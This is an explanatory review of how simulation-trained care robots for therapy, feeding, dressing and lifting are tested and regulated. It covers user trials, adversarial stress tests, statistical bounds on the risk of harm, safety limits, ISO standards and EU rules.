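CARESSER needs about an hour of a therapist's time with each patient before the robot can start. A robot could begin sooner if it reused a policy learned for similar people. Stolarz, Mitrevski and colleagues (2024) studied this approach in *Learning-based personalisation of robot behaviour for robot-assisted therapy*, using QTrobot, a small humanoid. The robot reads out three, five or seven words for emotions, and the user repeats the sequence by tapping pictures on a tablet. The policy chooses how long the next sequence is and whether to encourage or challenge the user.

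The data came from 20 university students and research staff rather than patients, although the title mentions therapy and the researchers hope to help children with autism. Software sorted the participants into groups of 11 and 9, which had similar success at the game but different levels of engagement. It then built a simulated user for each group by fitting a statistical model to that group's results.

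Even the difference in engagement is doubtful. A classifier trained on people acting engaged or disengaged scored engagement from the direction of the face and eyes. Some participants closed their eyes to concentrate on the words, which could have lowered their engagement scores. The classifier also tended to label people as disengaged when they sat too far from the robot. A policy rewarded partly on this measure could learn to interrupt someone who is concentrating. The classifier could make such errors more often with patients, who may have unusual posture or eye movements.

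Stolarz and colleagues used the simulated users to test whether a policy learned for one group helped in training for the other. When the policy for the less engaged group started from the one learned for the more engaged group, it trained faster and ended slightly better than a policy trained from scratch. In the other direction, the results didn't change during training. The researchers suggest that the more engaged simulated user gave mainly positive rewards, which did little to change the policy. They had also turned off random exploration during this training, because trying unsuitable actions could be a problem in therapy. This precaution may also make training with patients less likely to correct a policy, since a robot that never explores and is usually rewarded will keep its initial behaviour.

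Six adults, including three from the original 20, then played with the real robot. The simulation-trained policy mostly chose sequences of five words, which the models predicted would give the best balance of success and engagement. Participants gave the highest average ratings to a robot whose choices a supervisor had corrected during three practice sessions. But that robot had four sessions with each person while the others had one, and six people are too few for a reliable comparison. The supervisor's corrections also didn't decrease significantly over the practice sessions, so the robot had not yet learned to work without supervision.

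### A stroke exoskeleton that no patient wore

Luo and colleagues tested their exoskeleton controller only on healthy walkers. In *Pathology-Informed Personalized Exoskeleton Assistance for Post-Stroke Gait Rehabilitation*, Ou, Peng and Zhang (2026) train a controller for stroke survivors by adding impairments to a simulated walk. The real-world part of what they call a "simulation-to-real" method consists of recordings of 50 stroke survivors from a public dataset. They ran all their tests in simulation, and nobody wore an exoskeleton.

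The method starts with the joint angles of a healthy walk and changes them in three ways. To represent weakness, it shrinks a joint's movement by 20% to 60%. To represent stiffness, it compresses the range around a central angle and can shift the whole range to one side. Abnormal synergies, in which moving one joint drags another along, pull a joint towards a fixed posture when a linked joint moves. If q is the healthy angle at some moment and q_fixed is that posture, the new angle is

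(1 − w) q + w q_fixed

where the weight w depends on the linked joint. Random combinations of these changes produced more than 2,000 pairs of healthy and impaired walks.

The policy then learned how strongly to correct the hip, knee and ankle. Its output β runs from 0 to 1 for each joint, and the exoskeleton's target angle is

q_stroke + β (q_healthy − q_stroke)

At 0 the device follows the patient's own gait, and at 1 it commands the healthy one. This sensibly keeps the commands between two walks that real people have produced. After training the policy on the artificial walks, Ou and colleagues trained it further on recordings of 25 stroke survivors and tested it on the other 25. They repeated this with five random divisions of the group.

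The main measure was the squared difference between the resulting joint angles and the healthy target, so lower is better. Without any assistance, it averaged 31.4. These are the results for different kinds of training, with the policy's early layers either retrained on the patients' recordings or kept fixed:

| Training before the patients' recordings | Whole network retrained | Early layers kept fixed |
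|---|---|---|
| None | 14.9 | not applicable |
| Healthy walks with random changes | 14.3 | 15.6 |
| Healthy walks with modelled impairments | 12.8 | 11.9 |

Training on modelled impairments cut the error by about 20% compared with no earlier training, while training on random changes made little difference. The improvement came from the hip and knee, with no significant difference at the ankle. These results support the argument that domain randomisation has to include the right kinds of variation.

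The artificial patients' hips moved less than those of the real stroke survivors in this dataset (30.1 degrees instead of 35.6), and their knees moved more (51.1 instead of 44.7). These errors cancel out in the average across joints, which was 33.3 degrees, almost exactly the same as for the real patients. The average therefore makes the artificial patients look more realistic than they are.

A set of recorded angles also can't react to the device. When an exoskeleton bends a real patient's spastic knee faster, the muscles may tighten and resist, or the patient may lose balance. The healthy target came from a randomly chosen person, but a therapist might set a quite different goal for someone who has limited strength or is afraid of falling. The reward favours closeness to the healthy walk and has no term for the patient's own effort, so a device that does most of the work could score well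 while the patient practises very little.

Ou and colleagues state that their results don't establish safety on hardware or any clinical benefit. They propose running the policy on a physical exoskeleton next.

### Robots that disabled people have used at home

Feeding robots have had much more realistic trials. *FEAST* (Jenamani, Silver and colleagues, 2025) describes one in which two disabled people each used a robot at home for three meals in January 2025. One has multiple sclerosis and can lean forward to take a bite. The other has a spinal cord injury and very little head movement, so the robot has to place the food inside the mouth. They ate alone, in front of the television and with other people, and researchers rarely had to intervene. Both said the robot gave them more control over the meal than their human caregiver did.

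Behaviour trees, a kind of flowchart, control this robot. They set out which action comes next and what to do if an action fails, and they include settings such as speed that a user can adjust. Users ask for changes in ordinary language, and a language model translates the request into an edit. The system allows only certain kinds of edit and checks them for safety before the robot acts on them. This is a much more limited use of AI than letting a trained network decide how to move, and it makes the robot's behaviour easier for the user to predict.

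A second system relies even more on the user's decisions. *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System* (Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues) describes a robot arm that mounts on a wheelchair or a hospital table. The user selects a piece of food on a camera image with whatever device they normally use to operate a computer. Software then plans the arm's path, and the user can pause or redirect the arm at any time. As the arm approaches the face, it stops if the force on the fork exceeds 1 newton (about the weight of a small apple). Assistive Gym's penalty begins at ten times that force.

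Six people with motor impairments used this robot to eat a meal of their choice in a cafeteria, an office or a conference room. One of them then used it at home for five days and ate ten meals with it. Most users rated its usability as average or better and thought it gave them more independence than a caregiver does.

People who need help eating also tried earlier feeding robots. *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (2019) describes a system that nine able-bodied people tried, followed by eight people whose disabilities made it hard to feed themselves. Henry Evans, who has quadriplegia, also used it to feed himself at home. A team at Cornell University tested another robot with 13 care recipients in a laboratory, a medical centre and a home, according to Advanced Science News' *Using machine learning robotic feeding system empowers users with mobility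 issues*. That robot uses two cameras to help track the user's mouth.

The feeding robots that people can buy are simpler still. Jenamani and colleagues name two that are still sold, Obi and Neater Eater, which use hand-programmed motions. The researchers blame such fixed motions for the limited uptake of feeding robots, so more adaptable ones are needed. But the two recent research systems adapt mainly through the user's choices, and their overall control doesn't come from a policy trained on a simulated person, so their success isn't evidence that such training works. A simulation-trained feeding robot would have to do better than these systems to be worth the additional risk.

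A weakness of the home trials is that the people who used the robots were also co-authors. They had worked on the designs for months or years and knew how to recover from problems. A new user might find the same robot confusing. The five other participants in Nanavati and colleagues' cafeteria and office trial are better evidence about new users, although each used the robot for only one meal.

Robots that help by talking have also been tested in homes. ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes a University of New Hampshire trial with Brian Marquis, a 59-year-old man who has dementia and a brain injury. Several times a day, a wheeled robot called Stretch 4 comes out of the hallway to remind him to eat lunch or drink water, or to ask whether he wants to exercise. If he says yes, it shows him a workout video.

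This is close to what the simulated dementia studies aim for, but the couple's experience doesn't test those simulators. A test would have to compare the timing and wording that a simulation-trained policy chooses with a simple schedule of reminders. For this couple, the realistic alternative to the robot may often be no help at all. Brenda Marquis, who uses a wheelchair and cares for her husband, contacted the university because they couldn't find enough home care workers.

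### What goes wrong with real users

Before the home trial, Nanavati and colleagues worked with one of their disabled co-authors to list things that can go wrong during a meal. The robot may fail to find the user's face or stop too far from it. Food may fall off the fork, the wireless network may fail, and background noise may stop voice control from working. The user may cough, take half a bite, press the wrong button, or start talking to someone as the fork arrives. The simulated person in Assistive Gym does none of these things during feeding. Designers could add a cough or a half-eaten bite to a simulator fairly easily, but someone who doesn't need help eating might not think to.

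The co-author also noticed that users could solve many of these problems themselves if they had enough control. This suggests training robots to be easy to correct. Simulators usually reward a robot for completing the task without help, which doesn't teach it when to stop and wait for instructions. A robot that fails often but is easy to correct may be more useful to someone who can press a button than one that fails less often but can't be redirected. It would be less useful to someone with advanced dementia, who may not be able to correct it.

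CARESSER's patients ran into problems that its simulator didn't include. They made unexpected moves, and the robot sometimes had to call the therapist to restore the board. They forgot where a wrong token had come from, so they couldn't put it back as the rules required. Most of them tried to talk to the robot, although the researchers had told them it couldn't understand speech. The robot also spoke too fast for many of them, and the team couldn't slow it down. These failures were minor in a supervised room, but at home a person with dementia might become upset if a talking robot didn't answer them and nobody was there to explain.

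These accounts show what kinds of failure to expect, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often someone will get hurt, because the trials were short, most users could say what was wrong, and researchers were usually close by.

### What disabled users ask for

The 21 care recipients whom Jenamani and colleagues interviewed wanted different things from a feeding robot, and the same person often wanted different things at different times. While watching television, some would rather press a button than speak. Others wanted the arm to move out of the way after each bite when they ate with friends. Preferences could also change with a person's energy level during the day, and over the years as their condition changed. One of the two home users normally opens their mouth to ask for a bite, but talking would trigger the robot by accident, so they created a longer version of the gesture for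 social meals.

Changing the weights in Assistive Gym's reward can simulate a person who cares more about spills, but not one who wants the robot to behave differently when a friend visits. In their review, Nanavati and colleagues point out that earlier studies have shown users don't always want a robot to be as fast or accurate as possible, though researchers often assume they do when evaluating one. Some users want to choose each bite and decide when it arrives, even if the robot could do this for them. The co-author who helped to list the possible failures had been so uncomfortable with others feeding him that he sometimes didn't eat. With a robot, he said, "it would be me feeding me". A policy that feeds him efficiently without asking could score well in a simulator and still take away the control he wanted.

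Disabled people can help correct such assumptions before anyone builds a robot. The designers of RCareWorld consulted people with limited movement, caregivers and health professionals about their simulator. Nanavati and colleagues also recommend remote interviews, video studies and long-term work with a disabled co-researcher. These methods avoid much of the travel and fatigue that make laboratory trials difficult. Someone who can't spend an afternoon testing a dressing robot may still manage to watch a simulated patient for ten minutes and point out errors in the simulation.

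## Stress tests, trial numbers and limits on the robot

Developers can't tell from short trials with a few patients how often a robot will hurt someone. Before deployment, they can search a simulator for human movements that make the robot fail, and calculate how high the risk of harm could still be after trials in which no one was hurt. They can also build limits into the robot that apply whatever the learned policy does.

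### Searching for movements that make a robot fail

Ordinary simulation tests choose simulated people at random, so they can easily miss a rare movement that a policy handles badly. A tester can instead train the simulated person as an adversary, rewarded when the robot does badly. But an adversary with complete freedom can break almost any policy, for example by flailing in ways no real person would, and such failures matter little in practice.

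He, Erickson and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Assistive Robustness Via the Natural-Adversarial Frontier*, therefore penalised the adversary for moving unnaturally. Their task was itch scratching in Assistive Gym, with the itch at one of two places on the person's arm and a robot that doesn't know which. They trained a person and a robot together, froze the person's policy, and trained a new robot to help that person. It succeeded almost every time. They then recorded 40 attempts, about ten minutes in all, and trained an adversary to maximise

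−R(π_R, π′) − λ D(π′, π_H)

Here R is the reward that the robot's policy π_R earns with the adversary π′, and D measures how far the adversary's movements differ from those of the original person, π_H. To calculate D, a neural network learns to distinguish the two sets of movements. The number λ sets the penalty for unnatural movement. When λ is zero, the adversary is trained only to reduce the robot's reward, and when λ is high, it behaves much like the original person.

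Each value of λ gives a different adversary. The method, RIGID, trains 54 adversaries, concentrating on the values of λ where naturalness changes most sharply. It then plots the damage each adversary does to the robot's reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, against the adversary's naturalness, which is the share of its movements that the network misclassifies as the original person's. The outermost points form the natural-adversarial frontier, which shows the worst result found at each level of naturalness. The area under the frontier gives a single score, and a lower score means a more robust robot. Computing one frontier takes 648 processor-core hours, or about 20 hours on a 32-core computer.

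Many adversaries with naturalness between 0.4 and 0.8 caused failures in robots that had almost never failed with the original person. Some failures involved unwanted contact, such as the arm hitting the person's head.

To check the search against real people, the researchers had eight novices use two of the policies in virtual reality, and one researcher deliberately tried to make the robot collide. At any given level of naturalness, RIGID had found more damaging movements than any of them produced. Under one policy, the researcher could send the robot into an unstable rotation just by extending an arm. That policy also had the worse score, but two policies are weak evidence that the score predicts how a robot will perform in use.

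The main weakness is that "natural" here means resembling one simulated person who had learned alongside a robot. A spasm would count as unnatural, although spasms are routine for some patients. The network also evaluates each moment separately, so it can't detect an implausible movement made up of plausible poses. He and colleagues suggest using recordings of real people instead. Many patients could provide ten minutes of movement, though one patient's recording would represent only that patient.

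A frontier doesn't show how often people make the harmful movements. It may also make the robot look safer than it is, because the training involves chance and can miss a worse movement. A search that finds a failure is therefore much more informative than one that finds none.

### Unfamiliar simulated partners

A robot might cope better with new people if it could work out during a session how each of them behaves. *Learning Representations that Enable Generalization in Assistive Tasks* (He, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) presents PALM, a system designed to do this. A network compresses the last few steps of the interaction into four numbers that describe the person, and learns to predict the person's next movement from them. Because the robot can observe a new user's movements, it can keep improving these predictions without anyone supplying a reward.

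The unfamiliar people in their itch-scratching test had itches on a part of the arm where nobody in training had one. These are the average rewards, scaled against an ideal robot that has the hidden information:

| Simulated population | Familiar people | Unfamiliar people | Unfamiliar people, after adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itches along a line | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Itches over the whole arm | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
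| Whole arm, three levels of activity | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.29 |

Adapting to each new person used 150 seconds of their data and helped only slightly. In the top row, the gain was smaller than the variation between training runs. PALM still generalised better than a standard network with memory, which fell from 0.79 to 0.25 on the same population. The bottom row is more worrying for care, because once the simulated people varied in how much they moved, the robot earned only a third of the possible reward even with people it had trained with.

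Hinckeldey and colleagues tested robots on a wider range of unfamiliar partners in the Assistax benchmark. Its simulated people differ in how hard and how fast they want the robot to touch them, and in how much they mind repeated new contacts. The robot receives these preferences as numbers, so it doesn't have to guess them. Even so, almost all the reward it lost with new people came from failing to satisfy their preferences rather than from failing at the task. A gentler-touch setting on a care robot might therefore do very little if the robot had never practised with someone who wanted gentler touch.

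A person and a robot can also work badly together for reasons that aren't medical. In an Assistax bathing task, two person-robot pairs developed different routines, which scored 123 and 119 points. When the pairs swapped partners, the scores fell below 60.

Assistax is fast enough to make such tests practical. A typical training run takes about 20 minutes, compared with more than eight hours in Assistive Gym. But it doesn't simulate cloth or soft bodies, so it can't show whether a robot would snag a sleeve or damage skin.

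Good performance with unfamiliar partners doesn't guarantee a good result against an adversary. RIGID's scores for four ways of training the scratching robot illustrate this:

| Training | Area under the frontier (lower is better) | Success with ordinary simulated people |
|---|---|---|
| One simulated person | 0.630 | 100% |
| Three simulated people with different random starting points | 0.584 | 83% |
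| PALM | 0.668 | 95% |
| One person, plus failures found by RIGID | 0.473 | 100% |

The 2023 paper describes the existing robustness methods as improvements on ordinary training, but by its own figures, PALM did slightly worse than ordinary training. This fits the 2022 paper's acknowledgement that PALM would probably fail with an adversarial person because it has no safe behaviour to fall back on.

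The robot in the bottom row spent 15% of its training time with the most damaging adversaries. Its score improved greatly, and its ordinary performance did not get worse. However, RIGID both supplied those adversaries and calculated the score, so the robot may have become robust mainly to the kinds of failure RIGID is good at finding. Testing it against adversaries found by a different search method would be fairer.

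### How much risk a clean record allows

Real trials can put an upper limit on how often harm occurs. Suppose that each trial has the same probability p of causing harm and that the trials are independent. The probability that n trials in a row are harmless is then (1−p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

(1−p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1−p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1−p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

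A hypothetical dressing robot has injured no one in 168 trials, 14 with each of 12 people. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/168, or about 1.8%, on the chance of injury per trial. A care recipient who gets help with a sleeve twice a day is helped 730 times a year, so this record doesn't rule out about 13 injuries a year.

The bound also assumes that the trials are independent, and 14 trials with the same person are not. A robot's technique may hurt people with a particular shoulder problem every time and never hurt anyone else. To bound the share of people at risk, the calculation has to count people rather than trials. The approximation is rough for small numbers, so it is better to solve (1−p)¹² = 0.05 directly, which gives about 22%. The results are therefore compatible with a robot that would harm one person in five. If 5% of people had the shoulder problem, a group of 12 would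 include none of them more than half the time (0.95¹² = 54%).

A team needs about 3,000 harmless trials to show that the risk of harm is below 1 in 1,000 per trial. At two sleeves a day, a risk of 1 in 1,000 would still allow an injury about every 500 days. If one trial causes harm, the upper bound on the risk rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of trials, so the team needs about 4,700 trials in total.

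Most robot studies are much smaller. According to *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), practical constraints often limit tests of robot manipulation to between 10 and 60 trials, and studies often don't report whether their comparisons are statistically valid. If a robot has no failures in 10 trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 26%. With no failures in 60 trials, the bound is 5%.

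These bounds apply only to the policy tested and to people like the participants. Three thousand trials with students would set no limit on the risk to people with fragile skin. The team must also decide beforehand what counts as harm and then look for it, since a bruise may not show until the next day. If an operator stopped the robot in 5 of the 168 trials because someone was about to get hurt, those trials count as failures, and the upper bound on the failure rate for the robot on its own is about 6%.

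### Adding simulated trials to real ones

Most teams cannot run 3,000 real trials, but they can supplement a small number of real trials with simulated ones. Prediction-powered inference uses the real trials to measure and correct the simulator's average error. Pooling the two kinds of trial without this correction would carry the simulator's errors into the result.

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, applied it to a robot arm that picks up objects. For n real trials, they also simulate the same object in the same position. They then run N further trials in simulation only. If Y is a real score and f is a simulated one, the simplest version of the estimate is

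μ̂ = (average of f over the N extra trials) + (average of Y − f over the n matched trials)

Suppose a robot succeeds in 90% of 2,000 simulated trials. It also succeeds in 39 of 50 real trials (78%) and in 44 of the simulated copies of those 50 trials (88%). The simulator overestimates success by 10 percentage points, and subtracting this from the original 90% gives an estimated real success rate of 80%.

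The estimate is right on average even if the simulator is poor, but a poor simulator can make it less precise. When N is very large, the simulated average is almost exact and nearly all the remaining variance comes from the correction. It equals Var(Y − f)/n, compared with Var(Y)/n for the real trials alone. Simulation therefore helps only if

Var(Y − f) < Var(Y)

Since Var(Y − f) = Var(Y) + Var(f) − 2 Cov(Y, f), Var(Y − f) is smaller than Var(Y) only if the covariance is more than half of Var(f). If real and simulated scores have equal variance, their correlation has to be above 0.5. The simulator must therefore be fairly good at predicting which trials will go badly, not just the overall success rate.

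Badithela and colleagues tried three cases with 60 matched trials each:

| Policy tested | Average real score | Correlation with simulation | Var(Y) | Var(Y − f) | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on one object | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
| General policy, including a hard starting position | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
| General policy, easy starting positions | 0.98 | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

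The bottom row most closely resembles a care robot that is nearly ready for use. When almost every trial succeeds, there is little variation for a simulator to predict. The problem is even clearer for rare harm. If the simulator never produces a certain injury, f is 0 in every trial and the formula reduces to the average of the real trials. Even a million simulated dressings would then add no information about that injury.

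Matching is also harder with people. The researchers could model a toy tomato from a single photograph, but copying a dressing trial in simulation means reproducing one person's body and reactions. The real trials also have to be a random sample of the situations the robot will face. Healthy volunteers aren't a random sample of patients, and the correction can't fix that.

*X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for matched trials by training a network to predict real results from any related data, such as simulations or tests of earlier policies or other robots. The network's predictions replace f. Errors in the predictions don't bias the estimate, as long as the team keeps some real trials out of the training and uses them for the correction. The method also needs descriptions of situations from the intended setting that are easy to collect. For a dressing robot, these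 might be measurements of patients' arms, which patients could provide without the robot touching them.

In tests on self-driving and robot manipulation, the method cut the variance of the estimate by up to 38.4%, which is equivalent to saving the same share of real trials. Even if the saving were as large for estimates of rare harm, a study that needed 3,000 trials would still need about 1,850.

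### Testing an update before it acts

A team that already has a safe robot in use can test a new policy on records from the old policy. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) describes a method, Dejavu, that does this before the new policy has controlled the real robot.

The method gives more weight to recorded actions that the new policy would choose more often. If the old policy gave a hint half the time in some situation and the new one would do so 80% of the time, each recorded hint gets a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. Let c be the harm recorded at each step, on whatever scale the team has chosen. The expected harm under the new policy is then the average, over the old sessions, of

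Σ γᵗ (w₀ × w₁ × … × w_t) c_t

where w is the weight at each step. The software calculates an upper confidence bound on this average and allows the update only if the bound is below a set limit. The simulator's accuracy doesn't affect the guarantee. A bad simulator produces poor candidates, which fail the test or need more data to pass it.

The method also handles a long series of updates. If every update had a 5% chance of wrongly passing, an unsafe one would probably get through eventually. Dejavu sets a limit on the total error probability over the robot's whole lifetime and divides it among the tests. In the simplest version, the first test gets half of that limit, the second a sixth, the third a twelfth, and so on. These fractions add up to 1, so the total never exceeds the limit, however many updates follow.

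This would suit a prompting robot that chooses among a few kinds of help. It suits lifting much less, because the old policy must sometimes take every action the new one might take, and a robot shouldn't vary its grip at random while holding a patient. Long sessions are also difficult because the weights multiply. Ten steps with a weight of 1.6 each give about 110, so a single session can dominate the result. Tangri and Calliess keep new policies close to the old one and cap the weights, but when the cap takes effect, the new policy looks safer than it is. Safety here also means low average harm, so a policy that is gentle with most people and rough with a few could pass.

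### Limits that don't depend on the policy

No realistic number of tests can rule out every dangerous action, so a care robot also needs limits that its policy can't override. These limits work best in software or hardware separate from the policy, because a fault in the policy's program could otherwise disable them.

A force cap stops the robot or makes it back away when a sensor reading is too high. The dressing study with moving arms, for example, ended any trial in which the force passed 18 newtons. But the force can keep rising while the robot reacts. If each centimetre of movement adds 5 newtons to the pull of a taut sleeve and the robot moves at 10 centimetres per second, a delay of a tenth of a second adds 5 newtons after the cap is reached. A sensor in the robot's wrist also can't detect whether a narrow seam is concentrating the pull on a small patch of skin.

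A speed cap reduces this overshoot and makes collisions less severe. The kinetic energy of a moving arm is ½mv², so halving the speed leaves a quarter of the energy. But a slow robot can still crush a hand against a bed rail, so a speed cap can't replace a force cap.

Compliant control makes the robot yield when something pushes against it. The controller treats the arm as if a spring and a damper connected it to its target position:

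F = K(x_target − x) − Dẋ

With a stiffness K of 200 newtons per metre, an arm whose target is 5 centimetres beneath the skin presses with 10 newtons once it comes to rest. A policy can still cause harm by choosing a target 20 centimetres away, which produces 40 newtons, so the controller must also limit that distance. An arm this soft can't do heavy work, because it would sag by 1.5 metres under a load of 300 newtons. Making it stiff enough to lift such a load removes much of the protection.

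A safety filter checks each action before the robot carries it out and replaces it if necessary. One common design keeps track of a safety margin h, such as the distance between the gripper and the person's face beyond a fixed minimum. It chooses the permitted action closest to the one the policy proposed, subject to

h(next) ≥ (1 − η) h(now)

If η is 0.2 and the margin is 10 centimetres, the gripper can use up at most 2 centimetres of it in one step, so the robot slows down as it gets closer. The rule depends on an accurate prediction of the next state. If the filter predicts the person's movements with the same simulated person the policy trained on, it will miss the same sudden head turns as the policy. The rule may also leave no permitted action, as happened at about 4% of steps with the dressing robot's force filter.

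An emergency stop relies on someone noticing the danger and pressing a button. In the half second this might take, a robot arm moving at 25 centimetres per second travels 12.5 centimetres. Someone with paralysis needs a switch they can operate, for instance with the head or by voice, and someone with advanced dementia may not understand what the button is for. A supervisor's attention drifts, and if a robot is dangerous once in 1,000 sessions, the supervisor will usually watch hundreds of uneventful ones before having to react within a second.

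A robot that helps by talking needs limits on what it can say and how often, because limits on force and speed don't make its speech safer. For example, the rules might stop it from repeating a medicine reminder once the patient has taken the dose, or make it call a caregiver after two refusals. These rules are easy to enforce, but a permitted reminder can still upset someone.

### When stopping is dangerous

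Stopping usually makes an industrial robot safe, but a care robot that stops may leave the person worse off than if it had continued.

Lifting is the clearest case. If the motors lose power and have no brakes, the person falls. A fall of half a metre takes about a third of a second, too little time for a caregiver to step in. If the brakes lock the arms, the person stays in the air with their weight on whatever the arms touch, perhaps the ribs or armpits. The person can also slip, because the robot no longer adjusts its hold. AIREC's automatic stops while lowering the mannequin would have left a patient hanging above the wheelchair.

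The right response depends on how far the lift has got. Before the robot has taken any weight, it can withdraw. If the person is just above the bed, the robot can lower them again. If they are over the gap between the bed and the chair, it may have to hold still briefly and then move slowly to the nearer surface. Once the person is almost in the seat, finishing is probably safest, even if a motor is slightly over its limit. The robot needs backup power and a separate lowering routine that works when the policy has failed. A caregiver also needs a way to release the person by hand.

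Other tasks have milder versions of the same problem. If a dressing robot freezes while the sleeve is taut, the sleeve keeps pulling on the person and ties them to the machine, so the robot should back up a little and let go of the cloth. If a feeding robot stops with the fork in someone's mouth, the person has to pull away, which someone with very little head movement can't do.

### A test plan for one sleeve

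These checks work best if people are exposed to the robot only after cheaper tests have found no problems. The plan below is for a robot that pulls a sleeve onto the arm of someone with a stiff elbow after a stroke. The numbers are examples, and a real team would agree on its own numbers with therapists, patients and an ethics board before the first test.

1. Test the limits with nobody in reach. The team attaches the sleeve to a rig with force sensors, then triggers snags, power cuts, camera failures and emergency stops at every stage of the movement. The robot passes if the force stays below the agreed limit in 300 tests in a row and the sleeve comes free each time.
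2. Test the policy on simulated people it hasn't trained with. They should include people who pull away and people with several impairments at once. The robot passes if it succeeds in at least 90% of attempts with every group, and if no attempt exceeds the force limit.
3. Search for harmful movements. Several stroke survivors each provide about ten minutes of recorded arm movement, without the robot, as the standard for what is natural. The robot passes if two different search methods find no dangerous movement that therapists consider plausible.
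4. Replay the recorded movements, and the worst ones from the searches, on a motorised arm that resists as a stiff elbow does. The robot passes after 300 consecutive trials within the force limit, which puts the risk of exceeding it below 1% for those movements.
5. Dress 60 healthy volunteers of different ages, five times each, with an operator at the emergency stop. The robot passes if nobody reports more than mild discomfort or has a mark on the skin the next day, and if the operator never has to prevent an injury. A clean result limits the share of such people at risk to about 5%.
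6. Dress stroke survivors in a clinic with a therapist present. Five people go first, once each, and the team reviews the results before inviting 55 more. The conditions from the volunteer trial apply again. The therapist also examines each person's shoulder the next day, and at least four in five participants must say they would use the robot again.
7. Move to people's homes with a caregiver in the room, for 3,000 dressings spread over 300 people. The robot passes if nobody is injured and no caregiver has to step in to prevent an injury. This would limit the risk to about 1 in 1,000 per dressing, if the dressings are close to independent, and the share of people at risk to about 1%.

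After a failure at any stage, the team has to correct the cause and return at least to tests on simulated people, or to the rig if the correction changes the limits. A new policy or a different kind of garment also restarts the count of harmless trials, unless the team can show that the old results still apply.

The home stage is far larger than any care-robot trial described so far. In-person recruitment for the English dementia trial took about nine researcher-hours per participant, so recruiting 300 people at that rate would take 2,700 hours. A smaller team could stop at 60 people and 600 dressings, but could then claim only that the risk is below about 1 in 200 per dressing, and would have good reason to keep a caregiver in the room.

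## What standards and regulators ask for

A robot that passes such a test plan must still meet the legal requirements wherever its manufacturer wants to sell it, which depend largely on what the manufacturer says the robot is for. None of the main rules sets a level of accuracy for a simulated care recipient. However, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends a method for deciding how much checking a simulator needs, and it has accepted simulated patients for another kind of medical device.

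### Standards for robots that touch people

ISO 13482 is the international safety standard for personal care robots, such as household helpers and powered walking aids. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published the current edition in 2014. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* describes a second edition, which by June 2026 was a final draft awaiting formal approval. The draft covers service robots for personal and commercial use and adds material on functional safety, meaning the reliability of protective functions such as a limit on the robot's force. The 2014 edition applies until ISO publishes the new one.

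ISO 13482 excludes medical uses. The industrial robot standard, ISO 10218 (*Robotics*, 2025), also excludes healthcare robots and aids for physically impaired people. IEC 80601-2-78 covers medical robots that support a patient's movement, such as rehabilitation exoskeletons.

Care-robot developers still look to the industrial rules because they contain numerical limits on contact. These first appeared in ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share a workspace with people. The second part of ISO 10218 now includes such limits, according to IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety firm. The rules distinguish between a robot that clamps part of the body and one that only pushes it, leaving the person able to move away. For clamping, the 2016 limit on the upper arm is 150 newtons, while the dressing robot tested on moving arms stopped at 18 newtons.

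The pressure limits in ISO/TS 15066 come from a study at the University of Mainz. Researchers pressed a probe against 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults until it began to hurt. The specification sets each limit at the 75th percentile of the readings, so in three quarters of them pain had begun at or below the limit. That is a poor standard for someone whom a robot touches every morning, though it may be tolerable for an occasional bump in a factory.

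A robot that stays within the industrial limits could still injure a patient, partly because pain is a less useful warning in frail people. A healthy adult usually feels pain well before an injury, but someone with a spinal cord injury may feel nothing, and someone with osteoporosis can break a bone under a load that a healthy adult would tolerate. The limits for the arm are around 200 newtons per square centimetre, but less than a hundredth of that pressure can cause a pressure sore if it lasts for hours. The probe pressed straight into the skin, whereas a sleeve drags the skin sideways, which is a common way for fragile skin to tear.

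### Medical device, machinery or high-risk AI

In the European Union, a care robot is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as treating disease or compensating for a disability. A hip exoskeleton for stroke rehabilitation clearly qualifies. A robot arm sold to dress people who can't dress themselves probably does too, but the same arm sold as a household helper is ordinary machinery. A wheeled robot that reminds people to drink is also machinery, unless the manufacturer says it treats the symptoms of dementia.

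The Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, is due to replace an older directive on 20 January 2027. As adopted, it requires an outside body to assess safety functions that rely on self-evolving machine learning. This gives manufacturers another reason to keep force caps and similar limits separate from the learned policy.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI systems, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. A care robot's AI is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and that product needs assessment by an outside body. It is also high-risk if the Act lists its use. The listed uses include recognising emotions from biometric data such as faces and voices, so the list could cover a dementia-care robot that infers anger from someone's expression, even if the robot never touches anyone.

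These duties don't apply yet because an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the duties for listed uses moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products now start on 2 August 2028. The law firm CMS attributes the delay to late standards and guidance and to the slow creation of national authorities. In the meantime, a medical robot still has to satisfy the existing medical device rules.

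The rules for non-medical robots are less straightforward. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* reports that a provisional agreement in May exempted AI in machinery from having to comply with both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. The final text of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amends the machinery rules as well as the AI Act. Manufacturers of household care robots should check the amended machinery rules before planning around the 2028 date.

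### How the FDA judges a simulator

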